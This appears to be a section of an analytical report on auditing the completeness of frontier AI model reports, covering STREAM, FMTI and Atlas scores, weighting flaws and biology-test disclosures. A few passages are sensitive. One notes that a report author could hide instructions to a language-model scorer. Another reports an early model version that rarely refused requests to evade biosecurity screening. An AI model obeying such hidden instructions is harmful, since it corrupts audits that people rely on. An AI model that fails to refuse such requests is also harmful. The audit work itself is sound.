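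A statement such as "We omit our elicitation settings for security reasons" mentions the topic of the item without supplying the information, much like the vague statements that RECAP credited. The prompt should therefore define "withheld" as a separate answer and include an example.

Riehl and colleagues require their system to support each piece of information it extracts with a literal quotation from the paper. An auditor of model reports can do the same and use a simple program to catch invented quotations by checking that each one appears in the document. A person still has to decide whether the quotation satisfies the checklist item. A "no" answer has no quotation to check, so the auditor could search again with different wording and have people check at least some of these answers by hand.

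### Reports written for the scorer

Companies can make their reports easier to score without disclosing anything new. Mamirov and colleagues examined documentation for five frontier models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information and 8 for licences. They recommend that developers also publish the main facts as structured data in JSON, so that a program can find them more easily. For a model report, such a file could list each test with its number of questions, number of runs and confidence interval. This would reduce missed information, though the auditor would have to check that the file matched the report.

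Companies could also exploit a scorer that gives credit for vague statements. The easiest way to raise a score would then be to restate each checklist item as a claim, such as "We used a rigorous elicitation procedure, with an appropriate number of runs." A dishonest author could even hide instructions to the language model in the document. Heye and colleagues note that vulnerability to such manipulation is one of the unsolved problems in using language models for peer review.

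Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers may write to raise their scores. They expect the demand for detail and the three-model vote to make this harder. They may be right, but without a comparison with human raters, there is no evidence of how often the vote rejects sentences that lack substance.

An auditor can measure how often a scorer gives credit for empty sentences before any company tries to exploit this. The auditor takes a report that lacks a required piece of information, inserts a sentence that mentions the topic without supplying the information, and scores the report again. Repeating this for a few dozen items shows how often the scorer wrongly gives credit. The auditor can also delete a sentence that does contain required information and check whether the scorer marks the item as missing. Both tests take little work, and the auditor knows the right answer in advance.

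### Finding information and judging it

A language model that reliably finds the number of runs may still be a poor judge of the experiment's quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research, using pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced safety researchers had scored the proposals, and a model had to pick the one they preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which lead on many practical tasks, performed near chance.

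With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. Almost all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could explain their results. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents proposed inexpensive experiments based on new papers, predicted the results and chose among their own proposals. They were better at proposing experiments than at judging them.

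People also find this kind of judgement hard. Baig and colleagues had four researchers score each group of proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. Agreement between researchers in different pairs was 53% before the discussion and 68% afterwards, though the 68% covers only judgements in which they felt strong confidence. The 77% applies only to pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, so checklist raters have good reason to discuss their scores too.

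Choosing between research ideas is harder than filling in a checklist, so these percentages don't predict a scorer's error rate on model reports. But some checklist items also require judgement. To apply STREAM's elicitation criterion, for example, a scorer needs some idea of which missing details could have changed the result. The table shows one way an auditor might divide the work.

| Item | What the scorer has to do | Who should answer |
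|---|---|---|
| Number of complete runs | Find a number for the right test | Model, with a person checking the quotation |
| Outside evaluators | Find names and what access they had | Model, with a person checking the quotation |
| Confidence interval | Find it and work out which variation it covers | Model, then a person with some statistics |
| Sufficient detail on elicitation | Decide which missing details matter | Two people, separately |
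| Link from results to release decision | Decide whether the report connects them | Two people, separately |

An auditor can give the model more of the work by splitting a judgement into facts that the model can look for. For elicitation, these are the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts per question and the compute limit. People who know how such tests work still have to decide whether those facts are enough.

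## Turning the answers into a score

Once the answers are settled, the auditor has to choose a formula for the completeness score. Two reasonable formulas can rank the same reports differently. The formula used in the evolutionary computation study can even lower a paper's score when its authors share more.

### How sharing code can cost points

Some checklist items apply only if the answer to an earlier one is "yes". Apart from an item on supplementary material, Da Ros and colleagues computed their score from 35 items. Twenty don't concern artifacts, one covers whether the authors provided an artifact, and 14, such as whether the code runs, apply only if they did.

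Suppose a paper satisfies 13 of the 20 non-artifact items and has no artifact. The artifact item is a "no" and the 14 items that depend on it are NA, so the paper scores 13/21, or 0.62. Its authors then upload their code, which is untidy and satisfies only 4 of those 14 items. The paper now has 13 + 1 + 4 = 18 yeses out of 35 and scores 0.51. Its score has dropped even though readers now have the code as well.

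For this paper, sharing the artifact raises the score only if the artifact meets at least 8 of the 14 requirements. In general, a paper with *a* yeses among the 20 non-artifact items gains only if its artifact meets more than 2*a*/3 − 1 requirements. The artifact must meet 4 requirements if the paper has 6 yeses and 12 if it has 18, so sharing code is riskiest for authors who document their experiments best.

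Da Ros and colleagues suggest that this may be why the award-winning papers scored no higher than the rest, even though they shared material more often. The study's dataset is public, so anyone could test the idea by comparing winners and other papers on the non-artifact items alone.

The items on statistical tests cause a milder version of the same problem. A paper with 12 yeses on its 18 other applicable items scores 12/19, or 0.63, if it has no statistical test. If it includes a test but omits the significance level and any correction for multiple testing, it scores 13/21, or 0.62.

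A checklist for model reports can have the same flaw. Suppose one item asks whether a company compared its model with human experts, and three more ask who the experts were, how long they had and what tools they used. A company that made the comparison but described it badly gets one "yes" and three "no"s, while a company that made no comparison gets a single "no" because the other three items don't apply. If each has 12 "yes"es on 20 other items, the first scores 13/24 (0.54) and the second 12/21 (0.57). STREAM largely avoids this because a test without a human comparison has to meet two other criteria instead.

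There are several ways to repair the formula. The table applies three of them to the paper with the untidy code.

| Rule | Before sharing | After sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 13/21 = 0.62 | 18/35 = 0.51 |
| Separate scores for text and artifact | Text 13/20 = 0.65; no artifact | Text 13/20 = 0.65; artifact 4/14 = 0.29 |
| A missing artifact counts as 15 noes | 13/35 = 0.37 | 18/35 = 0.51 |
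| The artifact counts as one item, with partial credit | 13/21 = 0.62 | 13.33/21 = 0.63 |

Separate scores are the easiest to understand, and they let readers see when a well-written paper came with poor code. The third rule rewards sharing but makes artifacts 43% of the total. The last rule keeps a single score and here gives a third of a point for 5 yeses on the 15 artifact items, but even a perfect artifact adds only about 0.05 to that score.

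Whichever rule auditors choose, they can test it before scoring any reports. A short program can take made-up sets of answers, add one piece of information at a time and check that the score never falls.

### Who decides what counts most

Even when every item has the same weight, the person who writes the checklist sets the weight of each topic by choosing how many questions to ask about it. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) has 20 indicators on training data, five on the model's risks and five on measures against those risks. A company that discloses nothing about its training data can therefore score at most 80 out of 100, while one that discloses nothing about its model's risks can score up to 95.

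Mamirov and colleagues chose the weights for their AI Transparency Atlas deliberately. They wanted safety to count most, so they gave 25% of the score to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. But consider two developers whose documentation is perfect except for these gaps:

| Developer A withholds | Points lost | Developer B omits | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
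| Model architecture | 4 | Jailbreak tests | 4 |
| Training dataset | 7 | Deception tests | 4 |
| Training data processing | 6 | Manipulation tests | 4 |
| | | Child-safety tests | 4 |
| **Total** | **17** | **Total** | **16** |

Developer B scores 84 and developer A 83, even though B's readers learn nothing about four kinds of dangerous behaviour and A withheld only what companies usually regard as trade secrets.

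This happens because the two safety sections divide 45 points among 14 items, none worth more than 5, while the training dataset alone is worth 7. Equal weights would reverse the order. The framework's table has 36 items (its text mentions 23), so A would lose 3/36, or 8%, and B 4/36, or 11%. Equal weights would also give the 14 safety items 39% of the score, so the framework's weights raise their share by only six percentage points.

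Mamirov and colleagues argue that their weights expose dangerous gaps that an unweighted score would hide. Across 50 models, documentation of deception lost 148 points, hallucinations 124 and child safety 116. But each of these items is worth 4 points per model and could lose up to 200, whereas red-teaming results (from testers who deliberately attack a model) are worth 1 point and could lose at most 50. Red teaming would therefore rank below all three even if no developer mentioned it. Dividing each loss by its maximum gives 74%, 62% and 58%, which would show how much is missing regardless of how important the researchers thought each item was.

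Leščinskaitė, Paulavičius and Filatovas (2026), in *A MCDM-Based Framework for Quantifying Reproducibility Readiness in Machine Learning Research*, show how much changing the weights can reorder real papers. They scored ten papers on seven criteria, first with equal weights, then with more weight on data and code, and finally with more on how clearly the authors described their work. A paper on machine learning for network security ranked first under the first two weightings and fifth under the third. A paper on password guessing ranked joint sixth under the first, seventh under the second and joint second under the third.

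The researchers also varied each weight at random by up to 20%, 500 times. When they started from equal weights, 90% of a paper's scores typically fell within a band about 0.05 wide, and they conclude that people can't manipulate the ranking much by making small changes to the weights. But people who disagree about priorities differ by more than 20%. For example, the weight for describing the training procedure is 75% higher in the third weighting than in the first.

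Some rankings hardly depend on the weights. Wan and colleagues found that in FMTI 2025, Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did except two, one on bug bounties and one on data deletion policies. Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, so Anthropic satisfied 13 indicators that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could overtake it only if those two indicators together outweighed the other 13. Modest changes to the weights could reverse the order of Google, which scored 41, and Amazon, which scored 39, because Google satisfied ten indicators that Amazon did not and Amazon satisfied eight that Google did not. For any two neighbours in a ranking, an auditor can report how many indicators each satisfied that the other did not.

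### Items that an average cannot replace

In any weighted average, high marks on some criteria can make up for low marks on others. On the seven criteria of Leščinskaitė and colleagues, a paper with no data, code or instructions for using the code can still get full marks for its trained model, hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), training description and readability. With equal weights, it scores 4/7, or 0.57, which is above the researchers' 0.5 cut-off for predicting that a paper is reproducible. They acknowledge that missing code or data can make reproduction impossible however good the rest is, and describe the weighted sum as an approximation.

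An auditor can prevent this by making a few items mandatory. For a dangerous-capability test in a model report, these might be the threat model, the elicitation settings and the link to the release decision. A report that omits the elicitation settings could then get "0.82, one of three required items missing". Adding detail about coding benchmarks would not remove the note about the missing item.

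The list of required items has to be short. STREAM requires a report to meet every applicable criterion, which is a clear rule, but it puts a report with one gap in the same class as a report with 15. Each required item also needs a precise definition, because one borderline answer can decide whether the whole report passes.

Weights for safety items are harder to justify than a list of required items. An auditor who gives jailbreak tests 4 points and the training dataset 7 would have to know how much reporting one makes up for omitting the other, and nobody knows that. It is more honest to weight items equally within each topic, publish a score for each topic, and name the few items that readers can't do without. Readers with other priorities can then apply their own weights.

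### xAI at 80% and at 14

In December 2025, two instruments produced very different scores for xAI, the company behind the Grok models. Mamirov and colleagues placed it among the frontier developers, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tying it with the image company Midjourney for last place.

The two checklists cover different things. More than half of FMTI's indicators are about the resources behind a model or what happens after release, such as energy use, the number of users and government contracts. xAI got one of the 34 points for resources. Judging by the published percentages for each topic, its other 13 points came from capabilities (1), the release process (4), rules for the model's behaviour (3), its acceptable use policy (3) and protections for products built on the model (2).

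But differences in coverage can't explain the whole gap, because the instruments also give different results on a subject they both cover. A developer with 80 points in the Atlas has lost only 20, so it must have at least 25 of the 45 points for critical risks and safety evaluation. FMTI has ten indicators on the model's risks and the measures against them, and xAI scored zero on all ten.

Much of this may come from differences in which models were scored. FMTI assessed Grok 3, and its team collected documents in May and June 2025. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), members of that team write that xAI shares no information about its models' risks or how it reduces them. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the card for Grok 4.1, published in November 2025, and found that it concentrated on refusals, resistance to attack and risks of misuse. Both descriptions could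 be right if xAI started publishing safety results between Grok 3 and Grok 4.1. However, the 80% is an average for xAI as a provider, and the Atlas paper doesn't list the models included.

The instruments also have different standards for similar items. FMTI requires a company to test before release and publish the results at release for a point on risk evaluation, and to provide code and prompts for a point on reproducibility. The Atlas paper doesn't give the number of points for documentation labelled "mentioned" rather than "detailed". The Atlas also accepts blog posts and states no rule that the developer must have written them, so an outsider's test of Grok might have earned xAI credit.

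Finally, people assigned the FMTI scores, while language models of unknown accuracy assigned the Atlas labels. Lenient labeling could explain why xAI, Meta and Anthropic all score about 80% in the Atlas after scoring 14, 31 and 46 in the FMTI. Newer documents could also produce this pattern if xAI and Meta had improved more than Anthropic.

Two people could test these explanations by scoring the Grok 4.1 card with the Atlas items. If they also got about 80%, the automated scorer would probably not be the cause of the gap. They could then score the same card with FMTI's ten indicators on risks and mitigations. A much better result than Grok 3's zero would suggest that xAI's documentation had improved. Until someone does this, neither 80 nor 14 can serve as a general measure of xAI's openness.

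### FMTI's fall from 58 to 41

FMTI's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI reported this under a headline about declining transparency, though it reminded readers in the article that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new.

The group of companies also changed, as five of the 14 from 2024 left and four new ones joined. The published scores allow a rough breakdown of the fall.

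| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine returning companies in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

The returning companies' scores fell by about six points on average, which accounts for only a third of the total drop. The rest came from companies with above-average scores leaving and from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joining with an average score of 21.5.

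The six-point average also hides large differences. Wan and colleagues list the drops for six of the returning companies:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

AI21 Labs' score also fell, by less than ten points, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, offsetting nearly half of the other companies' losses.

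Some of these companies did become less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta stopped disclosing how many chips it used, giving only their type and total running time. Anyone could download the Mistral model scored in 2024, but not the one scored in 2025.

The new indicators could have lowered scores even if companies had disclosed as much as before. In 2024, a company got a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to get, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them, so the net effect is hard to guess.

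Company participation also changed. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports for the index in 2024, but in 2025 the FMTI team had to prepare the reports for Anthropic and Mistral from public sources. The team's reports scored about half as high as those companies prepared, partly because companies can include facts they have never published elsewhere. Some of Mistral's 37-point drop may therefore reflect less cooperation with the index. More cooperation had coincided with higher scores a year earlier, when the average rose from 37 to 58 after FMTI began asking companies for reports.

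### Scoring old documents with the new checklist

To separate a change in the documents from a change in the checklist, an auditor can score both years' documents with both checklists. The figures below are invented.

| | 2024 checklist | 2025 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 documents | 60 | 47 |
| 2025 documents | 54 | 42 |

The published scores fell 18 points, from 60 to 42. The columns show that the documents themselves became worse by six points on the old checklist and five on the new one. The new questions account for the remaining 12 or 13 points.

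The two columns won't always agree so well, because companies write for the current checklist. In 2025, FMTI gave companies sample answers for the first time, and IBM copied their format almost throughout. An IBM report from 2024 would do worse on the 2025 checklist partly because nobody had asked IBM those questions. Each checklist therefore favours documents from its own period. Economists face a similar problem when they choose between last year's shopping basket and this year's to measure inflation, and they often calculate it with both. If both checklists show a decline, the auditor can be fairly confident that it is real.

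The comparison has to include the same companies in both years and, ideally, the same raters, but it doesn't require scoring everything again. For FMTI, an easy first step would be to publish the nine companies' results on the nine unchanged indicators for both years. The questions would be identical, though 81 answers per year are too few to measure the whole industry.

### What to publish with the score

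An auditor who publishes the following four things lets readers redo the arithmetic.

| Publish | Contents |
|---|---|
| Item table | Every answer for every report, with the page or quotation behind it |
| Range | The lowest and highest score under the stated treatments of withheld items and choices of weights |
| Rules | The wording of the items, which items depend on others, when NA applies, the weights, the accepted sources and who or what did the scoring |
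| Date | The day of scoring, the model's name and the saved version of each document |

The item table matters most because it lets readers ignore training data if they care mainly about child safety, or replace the formula if they distrust it. Leščinskaitė and colleagues print an interval beside each paper's average score, and model reports could be given a range in the same way. That range would be better calculated from a few weightings that users might choose, such as equal weights and weights favouring safety tests, than from random changes of 20%.

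If two companies' ranges overlap, the auditor can check whether one still scores higher under every rule, and list them as tied if neither does. When the checklist changes, the auditor should publish scores from both versions for at least one year, so that readers don't mistake the effect of stricter questions for a company becoming more secretive.

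## What checklists have found in frontier AI reports

Only a few teams have applied detailed checklists to frontier AI reports, mostly to documents from 2025. Their scores aren't comparable, because one team graded individual biology tests, another graded whole companies, and a third graded database records of benchmark results. The teams still found some of the same gaps.

### Three reports graded with STREAM

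For their comparison with STREAM, Reed and colleagues chose the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developers had promised to test their models for chemical and biological risks. These were among the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little about biology to grade, so the results probably make the industry look better than it was. All three reports came out before STREAM, so developers who left out an item weren't refusing to follow the standard.

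| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Possible STREAM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 0.28–0.48 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 | 0.18–0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its highest count) | 11 of 23 | 0.24–0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (its highest count) | 5 of 19 | 0.13–0.26 |

The third column counts criteria that were fully or partly met, so its figures are not scores. A partly met criterion earns only half a point, so ProtocolQA's 11 of 20 could mean as few as 5.5 points. Only eight criteria got full marks for any test in any of the reports, so ProtocolQA can have at most 8 + 3 × 0.5 = 9.5 points out of 20, or 0.48.

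All four ranges lie below 0.62, the average for the evolutionary computation papers. But Da Ros and colleagues gave those papers full credit for any valid evidence, which STREAM doesn't do, so its stricter marking explains part of the gap.

Reed and colleagues also combined the tests by taking the best mark any of them earned on each criterion. By this measure, the three reports at least partly met 16 criteria "of 23 total" and missed seven. STREAM has 28 criteria, and the paper doesn't explain the smaller number. Most likely it counts STREAM's alternatives once, since no test has to meet more than 23. The totals in the table support this reading, since 19, 20, 22 and 23 are exactly the four that STREAM's alternatives allow. The paper probably didn't count only STREAM's first five categories, which also have 23 criteria, because one of the seven missed criteria is in the sixth. The 16 criteria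 are 70% of the paper's total but 57% of STREAM's 28.

No test in the table met more than 11 criteria, even partly, but the three companies together met 16. They could have closed much of that gap by adopting one another's reporting practices. For example, all three used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores.

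The missing human scores greatly affected what readers could conclude. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it was somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores already published by other researchers. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the virology comparison favours the model because the experts had faced a harder version. Scores clearly below the experts' would have been some evidence that the model wasn't dangerous, but the added scores showed that these tests didn't provide such evidence.

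Reed and colleagues single out three of the seven criteria that no report met even partly: a sample question with an answer, a detailed enough description of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used 33 private questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which have quite different implications for risk.

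### Thirteen companies, from 14 to 95

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than testing. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, using one flagship model per company. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI, Claude 4 for Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 for Google, so the index and the STREAM comparison cover some of the same models.

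Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and disclosed six items that no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

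The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 and the other six about 25. Companies that are willing to write a report are probably more open to begin with, so this gap doesn't show that cooperating with the index doubles a company's score. The seven also included all three companies in the top group, which pulled up the average. The other four (Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) averaged 36.5, and all of them scored lower than Anthropic, which got 46 even though the researchers had to compile its report.

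Companies do disclose new information through the reports, though, on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 edition. IBM's score of 95 therefore doesn't mean that its model card alone answers 95 of the questions.

A company's type of business seems to matter more to its score than whether it lets people download its models. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned around five times as many points as the rest on the resources behind their models, according to Stanford CRFM. Among developers of downloadable models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

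The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. The similar scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish the companies' motives.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing used for training, how people use their models and the models' effects on the economy. They disclosed more about testing, but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. STREAM has no criterion for this overlap, so a report could get a perfect STREAM score without disclosing it.

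The index doesn't seem to have a 2026 edition yet, and companies have replaced most of the models in the 2025 edition. In a newer automated comparison, the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues scored most model providers below 60%. They didn't check their automated scorer against human scorers, so their results can't confirm the index's.

### What 100,000 database records leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines individual benchmark results. It combines a shared database of test runs, public catalogues of models, and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

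Each entry records one model's result on one measure of one benchmark. A program checks whether the entry includes the settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, these are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. Tests of agents also need details such as the plan and limits for the run. Of 50,461 entries, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum length from 95.6%. None of the agent tests had its plan or limits recorded.

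Developers and independent evaluators had both reported results for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the independent evaluators' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' included 0.0%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers document their own tests worse than independent evaluators do.

That may be true, but much of the difference could come from how the researchers collected the data. Some records come from testing software, which can save its settings automatically. Others come from programs that copy scores off public leaderboards, where the settings may never have appeared. If most of the developers' results were copied from leaderboards, a developer could have published the temperature in its system card and still have an empty field in the database. The exact zero also looks suspicious, because Reed and colleagues found that many model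 reports contain at least some basic information about elicitation.

Someone could find out with fairly little work by looking up the developers' original documents for the 180 combinations and counting how many contain the missing settings. Until then, the 0.0% is better evidence of what the database records than of what the developers reported.

The collection method probably affects the documentation figure even more. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in a 28-field form, equivalent to three fields. Many of the form's fields depend on the automatically generated descriptions, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had, so the median benchmark is almost certainly one of the 424 without one. It may have a thorough paper that the system never matched to it. At least one field, on whether a benchmark is still maintained, is filled only if someone volunteers the information, and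 nobody had. Even a correct figure would mostly concern the people who create benchmarks, not the companies that run them.

Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. This is a fair defence, since many people look up scores on leaderboards and won't search a 300-page PDF for the sampling temperature. But we can't conclude from it what the PDF contains.

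The finding about repeated tests depends less on empty fields. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. The researchers also found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. That threshold doesn't account for chance, which can produce a gap that large on a small test. Still, when published scores for the same model disagree this often, readers need the test settings to work out why.

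### Missing reports and missing risk ratings

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM audit of the 2026 system cards. Recent disputes have mostly been about whether companies published safety information at all.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by Reuters. SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. For 31 of them (3.6%), it could match a published safety result to the specific model. The result was available by launch for only nine (1.1%). SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813.

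The 857 releases average about 95 per company, so many are probably minor variants or specialised models. A company that published test results for its flagship could still have dozens of releases without published results. A separate percentage for flagship models would be more informative about risk. China Economic Review also gives no matching count for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests that they never published. Still, 22 of the 31 results came out only after the model was available to users.

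A missing report is easier to overlook when a closely related model has one. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. For GPT-5, OpenAI had also run its biological tests on the Pro version, because extra computing can raise the scores. An auditor who looked only for a card with "GPT-5.4" in the title would have counted the Pro version as documented.

Another dispute concerns OpenAI's own promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a nonprofit AI watchdog. In May 2026, OpenAI published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. The framework promised that OpenAI would rate each new model from one to three in four risk categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. SB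 53 also requires companies to follow their frameworks.

That promise can serve as a four-item checklist. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained none of the ratings, so each would score 0/4. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and described the new document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations.

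The older policy partly addresses the complaint, because readers could see that OpenAI had used it to rate Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyber risk. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that an AI system escapes human control. For that category, the cards had neither the promised rating nor a substitute. A checklist can't settle whether this broke the law.

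It's also unclear whether reports are getting better. Reed and colleagues had the impression that they were becoming more detailed, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined. It adds that system cards often mention outside evaluators without describing their methods. Both could be right if reports are growing longer without covering more of the important details.

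Auditors could test this on a small scale with the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which OpenAI still uses. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for this test, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) also has a section on it. If the same people graded both descriptions with the same rules, they could see what had changed in 18 months.

### Scoring a passage from a 2026 card

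OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card, published on November 17, 2026, describes an internal test called Bio-Probe, which measures how well a model predicts the outcome of biology experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the four-sentence opening description. The table compares that passage with ten of STREAM's criteria to illustrate the method, not to grade the card.

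| Criterion | Evidence in the passage | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and threat model | The model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. No attacker or type of harm. | Partly found |
| Results that would rule a danger in or out | None | Not here |
| Sample question and answer | Only the general format | Not here |
| Number of questions | 21 experimental results | Found |
| Question type and scoring method | The model estimates a probability. No rule for scoring it. | Partly found |
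| Origin and checking of the answer key | Unpublished results from seven academics. No description of any checks. | Partly found |
| Exact model version | None | Not here |
| Elicitation | The model sees the experimental context and a hypothesis. No prompts, tools or sampling settings. | Not here |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | None | Not here |
| Human or other comparison | None | Not here |

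An item missing from one passage may still appear elsewhere in the card. Turner notes that the card's material on biology runs from page 7 to page 22 of the PDF, and a rater would have to search all of it, and any general sections, before marking an item absent. The threat model, for example, could be on the card's separate page about biological and chemical threats.

The passage alone would earn between 1 and 2.5 points out of 10, depending on whether the three partial answers meet STREAM's minimum for half a point. The test could still score 10 if the rest of the card supplied everything else. That range is too wide to be useful as a grade, which is a good reason not to score a card from its summary or someone else's excerpts.

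Raters might disagree even about the one clear "found". The academics supplied 21 experimental results, which one rater might accept as the number of questions. Another might want the number of hypotheses, which could be higher because an experiment can test several. Raters should settle this before they grade other tests, because "tasks", "items" and "trials" could cause the same confusion.

With so few experiments, the missing uncertainty estimates would matter a good deal. If a model predicted 16 of the 21 results correctly (76%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 89%, so the model might be excellent or only slightly better than a coin toss. If several hypotheses came from the same experiment, the additional questions might not make the estimate much more certain.

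Since OpenAI calls the test exploratory, it may not have used the result to rule any danger in or out. STREAM's criterion covers such results only "if any" exist, so one sentence saying there were none would probably satisfy it. Providing a sample question is harder, because the academics haven't published their results yet and a real example could disclose their research. It could also spoil part of a very small test. OpenAI could instead make up an example in the same format.

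SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside report on the same model, clearly identifies the versions tested and their safeguards. It lists a version with the external biological filters turned off, another with no biological safeguards, and others with the full protections of the released product. A single refusal rate with no version attached would have hidden the differences between versions in SecureBio's test on evading screening. An early version without the external filters rarely refused requests, while every version with the full protections refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the external filters.

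SecureBio published its summary on December 2, fifteen days after the card. Under STREAM's single-document rule, the card gets no credit for details that appear only in the summary.

### Which gaps secrecy can explain

Companies rarely give a reason for each omission, so an auditor usually has to judge how plausible secrecy is as an explanation.

| Missing information | Where auditors found the gap | Can secrecy explain it? |
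|---|---|---|
| Training data and computing | Most of the 13 companies in the index | Largely |
| Use and economic effects | Most of the 13 companies | Partly |
| Detailed elicitation settings | All three biology reports | Partly |
| Sample question | All three biology reports | Partly |
| Overlap between training data and tests | All 13 companies | Hardly |
| Results that would change the conclusion | All three biology reports | Hardly |
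| Human scores or confidence intervals | Different reports on versions of the same test | No |

The case for secrecy is strongest for training data and computing, because competitors could learn from both. IBM still disclosed most of this information. It scored 95 points, so it missed at most five of the index's 29 indicators on data and computing. But IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model and may have less to lose.

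Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may withhold details of elicitation because they fear helping attackers or giving away commercially valuable methods. Either concern could justify withholding a particular prompt or technique, but hardly the number of attempts per question. Companies can also publish a sample question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024, before any of the three reports came out.

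Companies could report the overlap between training data and test questions as a single percentage, which would reveal very little about the data. They may not have measured it, or may not like the result. Each company that left out human scores or confidence intervals had a rival that published them for a version of the same test. The human scores that Google DeepMind left out were already public. Carelessness or lack of time seems a better explanation than secrecy.

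Companies' reluctance to specify in advance what would change their conclusions probably has more to do with flexibility. They often weigh many kinds of evidence together and may not want to be bound by a fixed threshold. Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests but, in the Opus 4 report, didn't specify how a different combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues propose that companies publish a set of warning signs that they could revise later.

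In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company explained only after making this change that recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

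## What a high completeness score does and does not predict

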